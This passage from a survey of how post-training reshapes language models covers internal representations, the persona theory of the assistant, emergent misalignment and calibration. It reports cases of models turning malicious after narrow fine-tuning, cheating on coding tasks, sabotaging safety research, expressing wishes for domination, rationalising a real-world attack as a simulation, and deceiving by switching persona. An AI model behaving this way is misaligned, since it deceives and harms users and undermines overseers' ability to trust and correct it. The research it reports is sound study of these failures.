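As with SFT, changing a few tokens can redirect a whole answer, and the mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that power sampling also departs from the base model mainly at a few points where the next token is uncertain. But Zhang and colleagues found that it brought no consistent gain on AIME, and only 18% to 27% of the reinforcement-learning gain on MATH500 across three models. Even when the base model's probabilities show where a choice matters, they may not identify the right one.

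With 256 tries per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture solved 67.5%, a statistically clear lead over the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be chance. Most of the improvement on a single try is therefore possible without the loss of variety that usually comes with it. The mixture runs both models at every token, so it is useful for research but impractical for writing answers.

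### What moves inside the network

Studies of the network's internal state also find a mixture of old and new. Du, Li and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). To find where a model stores a fact, they gave it a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, and a false one, such as that Seattle is in France. They then copied the internal state from the true statement into the false one, one layer and one token at a time, and recorded where this shifted the model's verdict from "false" towards "true".

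The important locations were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher in the Llama models. States copied from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model. Copying in the other direction often failed, so post-training had kept the old representations and added new ones.

Du and colleagues next looked for a direction in the network's internal state that separates true statements from false ones. They took the difference between the average state for true statements and the average for false ones. The direction from the Llama base model classified statements in the post-trained model about as well as that model's own direction did, with accuracies within 4 percentage points on all six test sets. This fits the idea that much of a model's knowledge survives post-training. But the statements were short and simple, so the test provides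 little evidence about new ways of solving long problems.

In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on mathematics and found a similarly local effect. The internal states for a few concepts became more tightly grouped in particular layers, while those for most concepts hardly changed.

Refusal changed much more. Du and colleagues found a direction for it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. The post-trained Llama model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut that rate to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. The base model already refused 21% of harmful requests, so it had some form of the behaviour before post-training. Adding the base model's direction made a version post-trained with SFT alone refuse 85% of harmless requests, but made the fully post-trained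 model refuse only 8%.

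## The assistant as a character learned from text

In the text a model learns from, certain habits tend to go together. Someone who is rude about one subject on a forum is usually rude about others, and a model that has learned such patterns will predict the next post better. According to the persona account, post-training draws on this knowledge to make one character, a helpful assistant, the model's default, rather than separately adding habits such as refusing harmful requests, admitting mistakes and answering under tidy headings.

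### Predicting who is writing

Suppose half the posts on a forum come from polite users, who end with "thanks" 80% of the time, and half from rude users, who do so 10% of the time. A model that ignores who is writing does best by giving "thanks" a probability of 45%, for an average loss of 0.69. If the model can tell from the rest of the post whether the writer is polite or rude, the loss falls to 0.41.

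To continue a story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what each character wants and knows. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) prints a story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a job reference. David secretly wants the job himself and writes a lukewarm one. Researchers use "persona" to mean a character with consistent traits and values that a model can write as.

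The idea is older than their paper, and they don't claim to have originated it. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a language model is best understood as a simulator of whatever produces text. The characters it simulates may have goals, but that doesn't mean the model has any.

### The persona selection model

Despite its name, the persona selection model is a theory and not a neural network. *The Persona Selection Model* sets out four premises.

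1. Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas. This includes guesses about the "Assistant" in a dialogue, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training examples act as evidence about this character. Training on answer y to prompt x gives more weight to versions of the Assistant that would answer x with y, and less to versions that wouldn't.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and context affect which version appears. A prompt full of exchanges in which the Assistant obeys harmful requests, for example, is strong evidence for a version that obeys them all.
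4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. To predict the chatbot, ask what this character would do.

Under this theory, post-training can still teach new skills. Nobody in the pretraining text used Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn it later, and it then treats the format as something the Assistant knows. The model can also stop writing as the Assistant. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, as in a programmer's template, Claude Opus 4.5 continued a Python script.

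The Assistant also has human traits that developers probably didn't intend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why people crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. This is weak evidence, since a model could repeat stock phrases without representing any speaker.

### Emergent misalignment

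Better evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues first showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code. In the training examples, a user asks for help finishing a program, and the answer contains a security hole the user didn't ask for. In one, the program is a medical app, and the answer passes patients' insurance data to a Python function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data.

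The fine-tuned models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed a wish to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. These answers were a minority, but they were more common than before fine-tuning. The change did not appear in models trained on secure code or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless purpose. The second control is more informative because it keeps the insecure code and changes only the reason for writing it.

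Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the theory, describes a similar case. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat, the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

None of this could be predicted from a list of the trained behaviours. The fine-tuning loss covers only the coding prompts, so if the network could adjust its answer to each prompt separately, the loss would not favour changing its answers to other prompts. Something the network uses for many prompts must have changed. On the persona account, this is the model's representation of who is speaking. A security hole that the user didn't ask for suggests a malicious or sarcastic speaker, while one the user requested suggests someone following instructions.

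The same reasoning applies to changes unrelated to harm. A model trained to use archaic bird names also answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, stating that the United States had 38 states. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on text stating that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it replied in German, although the training data had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

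Emergent misalignment has other proposed explanations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that training on insecure code erodes the good behaviour taught by earlier post-training. A simple version of this does not easily explain the bird-name result or the control, since training on requested insecure code should erode that behaviour too. *Follow the Gradient* also describes the proposal that general misalignment is a more stable, lower-loss solution for the network than misalignment confined to code. This is compatible with personas but doesn't require them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers have supported each explanation with different data, models and training methods, so the existing results cannot show which is right.

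### How far the analogy with evidence goes

The second premise is that training can be treated as Bayesian updating, in which each hypothesis gains weight in proportion to how well it predicted the new evidence. The table shows an example with insecure code, using made-up figures for three kinds of programmer.

| Programmer | Chance of adding an unrequested security hole | Starting weight | After one example | After two examples |
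|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 1% | 94% | 34% | 1% |
| Careless | 20% | 5% | 36% | 24% |
| Malicious | 80% | 1% | 29% | 75% |

If the user asks for insecure code, all three programmers are about equally likely to write it, so the weights don't change. This matches the control.

Fine-tuning doesn't match this calculation exactly. With a few more examples, the calculation would make it almost certain that the programmer is malicious, but real models give malicious answers only some of the time, even after training on a whole dataset. Someone reasoning by Bayes' rule also learns nothing from reading the same example again, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights on every pass. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the damage from unfamiliar facts came mostly from the later passes.

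Marks and colleagues also think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates a predictive model. In one of their tests, a user's message describes a coin flip that will decide whether the Assistant's next task is a dice problem (heads) or a script for poisoning a city's water (tails). The message breaks off just before the result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's sentence, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two results about even chances. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the character's traits leak into everything the model writes.

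### Traits inside the network

If the Assistant comes from characters learned in pretraining, the base model should already represent some of its traits. Researchers look for these with persona vectors. Like Du and colleagues' direction for truth, a persona vector v is the difference between two average internal states, in this case with the model expressing a trait and then its opposite. To steer the model, they add v to its internal state h at one layer:

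h ← h + c μ v/‖v‖,

where μ is the usual size of the state and c sets the strength of the push.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied this method to 17 snapshots of OLMo 3 7B from different points in pretraining. They studied the traits of evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. To suit base models, they described a character called Alex in the prompts and asked what he would do in situations such as finding a neighbour's wallet.

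Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector's effect levelled off early, while the humour vector's effect had barely emerged by the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (identical directions score 1), but could still steer the fully post-trained model. During post-training, SFT weakened only impoliteness. Evil and sycophancy weakened at the DPO stage, and RLVR had little further effect.

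These results are good evidence that some traits persist from pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues go further and conclude that post-training "only tunes its volume", but their test cannot rule out that post-training also adds something new. Du and colleagues, for example, found that removing the base model's refusal direction hardly reduced refusals in the post-trained model.

Similar methods link emergent misalignment to characters in the training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal state into many features, each active only occasionally. In four open models, training on harmful data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the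 time, and weakening features in misaligned models brought them almost back to normal. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Anthropic compared many roles in three models and found that the main direction of variation among them was how much they resembled the trained assistant. Consultants and analysts resembled it most, and ghosts and hermits least. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. They caution that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers will find a disproportionate number of them.

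Harmful training may blur the differences between characters as well as select one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models gave more extreme and less consistent answers when playing different roles. In a 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the internal representations of those roles also differed along fewer dimensions.

### Stories and early training

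If the model learns the Assistant's character from evidence about the Assistant, stories about other people should have little effect on that character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with no AI in them. In each story, one person asks another for advice. In some, the person asking becomes insulting, and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice.

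When 100 of the 6,000 stories were such stories, the fine-tuned chatbot gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. The rate after insults was 0.3% for the original model and 0.9% for one trained only on harmless stories. Traits could also transfer from stories whose dialogue didn't show them. In another experiment, a character's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, but the character still gave good advice about them. The chatbot trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

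Some characters influenced the chatbot more than others. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The chatbot picked up the helpful characters' habit more than the dismissive characters' habit, but this reversed when a system prompt made it dismissive.

*Story Imprinting* presents this as a possible conflict with the persona selection model. Writing a story about a saboteur at a user's request is little evidence that the writer is a saboteur. A defender can reply that the Assistant draws on what the model knows about helpful people, so stories that change this knowledge also change the Assistant. Similar characters have more influence, which fits that reply, but the second premise, as Marks and colleagues state it, does not predict how strong the influence will be.

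Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to instill the desired character during pretraining. A language model wrote short first-person reflections on about 10% of the documents, commenting on each passage based on a written set of values. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half benign. A special marker introduced every reflection. Post-training used 300,000 conversations in the same voice.

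The experiment compared models that saw the reflections throughout pretraining with models that saw the same ones only in its final stage. The test consisted of moral dilemmas with a risky option, such as hiding fabricated results from a life-saving drug trial. Only exposure throughout pretraining reduced how often models chose the risky option. Its advantage over late exposure was about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion.

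Late training protected the models at least as well as early training did against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The benefits of early training shrank when post-training used ordinary answers instead of answers in the new character's voice, so to get the full benefits, the model had to learn that this character was the Assistant.

The experiment is strong evidence that pretraining can shape an assistant's values, but weaker evidence that post-training selects among characters. The marker before each reflection also appeared in post-training, so the model had in effect been trained to write as the Assistant from the beginning. The experiment also used only two sizes of model, with more data for the larger one, so it is hard to tell how the advantage would grow.

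### Rewards that favour no single character

Reinforcement learning is harder to describe as choosing a character, because it rewards results whoever would produce them. The optimum of reward minus the KL penalty shows why. Suppose the starting model mixes several characters, with weight w(c) on character c, and let m(c) be the average of exp(reward/β) over that character's answers. The new weights are

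w\*(c) = w(c) m(c) / Z,

which has the form of Bayes' rule, with m(c) taking the place of the evidence. But the reward also changes the answers that each character gives. Suppose a scrupulous character has 95% of the weight and cheats on a test 1% of the time, while an unscrupulous one has 5% and cheats half the time. Cheating earns a reward of 1, honesty earns 0, and β is 0.2. The unscrupulous character's weight rises to 61%, as selection would suggest. The scrupulous character, meanwhile, now cheats 60% of the time, so it is no longer the character that the model learned from text.

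In the essay *RL creates split personas*, Jan Betley, who led the insecure-code study, argues that heavy reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever persona earns the reward in a given context. Other training cancels the general lesson that cheating is fine, but the model still learns that cheating is fine in situations like those where it was rewarded. Betley applies this to an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a software package on the real internet would be an attack, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. If training sometimes rewards hacking and never punishes a model for mistaking the real internet for a simulation, a model that makes this mistake can earn more reward. The essay presents no new experiments. A reply compares the result to addiction, in which a habit overrides the rest of a personality.

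Marks and colleagues describe how a model could deceive without any character lying. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be honest, so the deception would come from the switching, and studying either character would not reveal it.

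The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* considers artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argues that pretraining text contains no real examples of a superintelligent assistant, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate, and its values might not develop as a person's would. A reply argues that training changes a model in small steps, so the motives that earlier training strengthened would mostly persist. Neither side has direct evidence about such a system.

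### Whether the account could fail

A theory that can explain any result after the fact predicts nothing, and this one could also have explained a model that stayed friendly after training on insecure code. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. If the careless programmer in the table added security holes as often as the malicious one, the malicious programmer's weight would never pass 17%, however many examples the model saw.

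One reply is that the holes in the training examples often look too blatant to be accidents, and the theory only requires the fine-tuned model to give more malicious answers than the original did, not mostly malicious ones. Another is that the bird names are hard to explain the other way round, since people who use archaic names are more likely than others to be from the nineteenth century. Even so, estimating these probabilities before fine-tuning, perhaps from the base model, would allow a much better test.

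Marks and colleagues also use the theory to explain behaviour that no human character would show. When a chatbot states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or obeys a harmful request because of a string of gibberish, they suggest that the model is simulating the Assistant badly. That may be right, but it makes it hard to count such failures as evidence against the theory. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the theory also does not predict how coherent a character will be after fine-tuning, or whether that character fully explains what the model does.

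Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the network has no goals of its own and is like an operating system on which the character runs. At the other, the network has its own goals and only acts the part, which they illustrate with a shoggoth (an alien creature from horror fiction) wearing a mask. They are also unsure whether the theory will hold as developers put more computing power into post-training. They say it predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is their impression rather than a measurement.

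## Confidence before and after post-training

The pretraining loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its text, so those probabilities should help indicate how far to trust an answer. Post-training then changes them to serve other goals, such as producing answers that raters like or that pass a check. Whether they remain a useful guide depends on calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right.

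### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and calculate the share of correct answers in each bin. A reliability diagram plots that share against the bin's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The model is overconfident where points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it.

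The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n(m)/N) × |accuracy(m) − confidence(m)|,

where bin m holds n(m) of the N answers. Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 400 at 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The first bin is off by 10 points and the second by none, so the calibration error is 6 points.

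A model can have low calibration error and still be inaccurate or express confidence that is uninformative. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers everything with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Researchers therefore often report a second measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. *DiCal* (2026) warns that even well-calibrated confidence does not guarantee that a particular answer is correct.

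### Tokens, meanings and stated confidence

Confidence can mean several things in a language model, and results for one often fail to carry over to another.

Token-level confidence is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. It works well for multiple-choice questions, where one token (A, B, C or D) is the whole answer. It works less well for open questions, because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so each wording gets only part of the probability even if the model never names another city.

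Measuring confidence over meanings avoids this problem. A researcher samples many answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and takes the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. If 35 of 50 answers name Paris in any wording, the confidence is 70%.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "80%" or "fairly high". The model generates this statement by predicting tokens, like the rest of its text, so it may not match the probabilities the model assigned to its answer. Most users see only the text and judge a chatbot by its stated confidence and tone, while most research on calibration has used the probabilities.

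### Why predicting text favours calibration

Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its leading answer a probability of 70%, but the answer is right only 60% of the time. Ignore how the model divides the remaining probability, and let q be the probability of the leading answer. The average loss is then, up to a constant,

L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

The expected loss is 0.696 at q = 0.7 and 0.984 at q = 0.9. It is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.673. The model could therefore improve by giving 60% wherever it would give 70%. If pretraining has gone well, it should already have found a rule this simple.

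Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, build this observation into a theory of when a base model is calibrated over meanings. They prove that calibration is equivalent to what they call local loss optimality. For any way of grouping answers, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if its average loss can't be lowered by making the largest group more or less likely by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence in that group. A similar result holds for models that are nearly calibrated.

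The rest of the theory is partly conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes all the improvements that are easy for the network to learn, which is plausible but unproved for real models. They then ask when this kind of adjustment is easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as its eventual answer, it has to change the probability of its first token, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The". It can do that only if it can estimate, before writing anything, how often its answer will be Paris, though it does not need to know the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such estimates, updated as it writes, could make the adjustment with a small extra calculation, but they do not prove that the model would learn this calculation in training.

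The theory leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated on questions they can answer immediately. Training on rewards or preferences may break this calibration, because those methods do not minimise the next-token loss. Chain of thought may also break it, because a model that needs to reason in steps cannot predict its answer before working through the problem.

### More than 650 evaluations

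Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics questions and two sets of factual questions, one of which was chosen to be hard for GPT-4o. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics, after a chain of thought. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where needed. The combinations of model, question set and answer format came to more than 650 evaluations.

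Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. This suggests that calibration depends on the meaning of an answer rather than its wording. Size also made little difference, because base models with under a billion parameters got far more questions wrong than the largest ones but were correspondingly less confident.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. To see which kind of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT keeps the next-token loss, which penalises misplaced confidence, whereas DPO's loss depends only on how the model ranks pairs of answers. However,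 the comparison covers only one family of models, and evidence from other families is less favourable to SFT.

With chain of thought, even base models were poorly calibrated on mathematics, and they were unexpectedly underconfident. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at each problem reach the right number, while the others go wrong in different ways. The most common answer is then always right, but only 60% of attempts give it, so the model's confidence is only 60%. The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so mathematics itself was not the cause. Post-trained models using chain of thought were underconfident on the school arithmetic problems and overconfident on the harder set.

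Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly by giving five Qwen 2.5 base models a small amount of extra training to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of their own final answers. The models were well calibrated in the cases where they learned this easily. They learned it least easily when using chain of thought, which was also where their calibration was worst. This is only a correlation across 15 cases, but the results could easily have contradicted the theory.

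The theory predicts calibration only when the questions and the distribution of their answers resemble those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a test built from misconceptions that are common in such text. Even a calibrated model can state falsehoods, as the next section explains.

### The size of the effect

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plotted reliability diagrams for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

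Even so, a finished model's confidence could be informative in that period. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical licensing questions where it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Developers have since mostly stopped publishing such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration measurements in any of them. Recent evidence therefore comes mainly from models whose weights are public.

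The clearest comparison is in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026). They tested six base models on MMLU, then tested the post-trained versions twice, once with the base models' plain prompt and once with the chat template. This separates the effects of post-training and the template, which most comparisons mix together. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points, based on the probabilities of all four options.

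| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, post-training raised calibration error by 13.1 points, and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the template. In each family, the larger post-trained model was much better calibrated than the smaller one, but still worse calibrated than its own base model.

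Not every study finds that fine-tuning harms calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that handle both images and text before and after fine-tuning, and found that calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened. One possible reason is that the earlier versions had seen few questions about images, so fine-tuning taught them about the kind of material in the test. A text model, by contrast, has usually seen many questions and answers before post-training.

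### How sharpening creates overconfidence

Much of the damage to calibration comes from sharpening the model's probabilities. Suppose a calibrated base model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and over many such questions each answer is right that often. Squaring and rescaling these probabilities, as before, gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. The leading answer is the same, so it is still right 60% of the time, but the model now gives it 78%, which makes the model overconfident by 18 percentage points.

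Sharpening also makes a single sampled answer more likely to be right. The base model samples the leading answer 60% of the time and is right on 46% of questions (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). The sharpened model samples the leading answer more often and is right on 53%. A developer who tracks only accuracy would see an improvement and no downside.

If post-training only sharpened the model's probabilities, a single temperature setting could undo it. For a single token, squaring the probabilities is the same as using a temperature of 0.5, and a temperature of 2 reverses it. Temperature scaling uses this idea by finding the temperature that gives the lowest error on questions with known answers, then using it to correct the model's confidence on other questions. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut the calibration error of the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B from 17.3 to 2.3 points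 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It only cut the error of Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU from 25.7 to 22.6 points, so some of the miscalibration evidently isn't uniform sharpening.

Rescaling also can't distinguish between answers that all have the maximum confidence. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o gave a raw confidence of 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7%.

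### Where the extra confidence comes from

In theory, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, should preserve calibration, and the Mistral comparison is consistent with this. But Tan and colleagues studied Olmo 2, whose developers released checkpoints from different stages of post-training, and found that every kind of post-training they examined made its calibration on TriviaQA worse.

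The studies may disagree partly because they measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence over meanings, while Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In the earlier example of asking which country Lyon is in, a base model might open with "France" 60% of the time and "Lyon is in France" 30% of the time. If SFT moves all of that 30% to "France", the probability of the first token rises from 60% to 90%, so the model looks more confident by token probability, even though its confidence that Lyon is in France stays the same.

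SFT can also do harm if it goes on too long. Nakkiran and colleagues note that image classifiers are often overconfident because developers keep training them for accuracy after the loss on new examples has started to rise. They add that developers of language models usually stop pretraining before that point. Fine-tuning can continue past it, as Khan and colleagues' run on competition mathematics did after step 1,000.

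Preference training can directly reward a model for expressing confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared how models with and without preference training rated their confidence in answers to common-sense questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. The models with only SFT used a wide range of scores, while those trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones.

They then looked for the cause in the reward models. They took pairs of answers from a standard reward-model test and added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two answers differed only in their confidence scores, the reward models consistently rated the one with the high score better, whether the answer was good or bad. When a bad answer had a high score and a good answer a low one, the reward models rated the bad answer better much more often than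 they had without the scores.

Even a small bias like this can have a large effect. If a high confidence score gets 0.2 more reward than a low one and β is 0.1, maximizing reward minus the KL penalty multiplies the odds of a high score by exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that gave high and low scores equally often would then give high ones 88% of the time, with no change in its knowledge. The data for training reward models seldom contain explicit confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues point out, so the bias presumably carries over from something more common in the data, such as a preference for a firm tone.

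**Checkable rewards.** In RLVR no rater judges the tone of an answer, but the reward still does nothing to preserve the model's uncertainty. In the earlier example of a strict grader, reinforcement learning raised the probability of a correct answer from 60% to 92%. That increase is harmless on the graded problem, because the grade is evidence that the answer is right. It becomes harmful if training also raises the probability of the model's leading answer to 92% on new problems, where no grade has shown that the answer is right.

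In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained, and trained it further on mathematics with GRPO. The model's average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Overconfidence | 0.312 | 0.362 |

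The total calibration error fell because accuracy rose a lot. Overconfidence, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, got worse, and the model was surer of the mistakes it still made. Under the formula Ma and colleagues print, overconfidence could never exceed the total error, so they presumably averaged it over the overconfident bins alone.

The starting model's developer had already post-trained it. Ma and colleagues call it the base model, by which they mean the model before their own training. Its error of 0.311 is therefore not evidence about how well a model fresh from pretraining is calibrated on mathematics.

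Their explanation is that a reward for correctness alone, without a KL penalty, is equally high whether the model puts all its probability on one correct response or spreads it over several. However, the feedback loop that makes common answers more common pushes the model toward a single response.

According to Tomihari, variety falls because rewarding a token in one context tends to raise its probability in others. This may also explain why confidence rises on prompts outside the training set. The effect depends on how similar the network's internal representations of the contexts are. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the representations of unrelated texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.61, out of a maximum of 1.

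Tomihari tracked the probabilities of the first token of each reply during reinforcement learning. Their entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, fell steadily. It was 1.5 after training on high-reward examples, compared with 2.4 after training on low-reward ones. Tomihari did not check whether the replies were correct, so the results show that the model became more confident but not whether it became overconfident.

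A chatbot's confidence in an answer also depends on who seems to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. On average, the six post-trained models in the earlier table were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The difference was 16 points when the researchers used the probability of the token "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 was also more confident in answers that appeared as its own, by 8, 11 and 22 points respectively.

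The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so a model was often rating an answer that it would never have given. Only one option could be right, but a model's ratings of the four added up to between about 200% and 315%, depending on the method. When the researchers put the answer in the user's turn, the total was between 135% and 243%.

Sycophancy would have produced the opposite result, making the model more confident in whatever the user proposed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that when an answer appears in the model's own turn, the model treats this as a sign that it must have been sure of the answer. The wording may also contribute, since one prompt for percentages used "your answer" and the other used "the answer".

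### Ways of repairing it

That last result suggests a remedy, which is to show the model its answer as though the user had written it and then ask for its confidence. On MMLU, this lowered the six models' calibration error by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The method requires no training or access to the model's weights.

Asking for a number without that change helps less. Tan and colleagues report results for three post-trained models on five datasets. Stated confidence was better calibrated than average token probability in 13 of the 15 cases, but its calibration error was at least 15 points in every case. Base models also state their confidence poorly. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them for percentages, the calibration errors ranged from 17 to 52 points, which suggests that learning to predict text well does not teach a model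 to report its own probabilities.

Leng and colleagues tried to repair the training instead. In one method, they trained the reward model further so that it preferred high stated confidence on good answers and low stated confidence on bad ones. In another, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score. They removed the stated confidence s (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) from the answer, obtained a score r for the answer alone, and compared it with a running average r̄ of recent scores. The final reward was

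r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5).

A stated confidence of 90% adds 0.4 to the reward for an answer that scores 0.5 above the average, and subtracts 0.4 if the answer scores 0.5 below. Both methods gave better calibration than ordinary PPO at similar or better accuracy. On school arithmetic, the retrained reward model cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. The methods need no answer key because they treat a high reward as a sign that an answer is correct. As a result, when a reward model gives a high score to a persuasive falsehood, they teach the assistant to be confident in it.

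**Using the base model's confidence.** Since the base model is usually better calibrated, Tan and colleagues use it to estimate confidence in the post-trained model's answers. After the post-trained model writes an answer, the base model processes the question and answer and assigns a probability to each token. The average of these probabilities is the confidence score. The user still gets the post-trained model's answer, and the method doesn't require questions with known answers.

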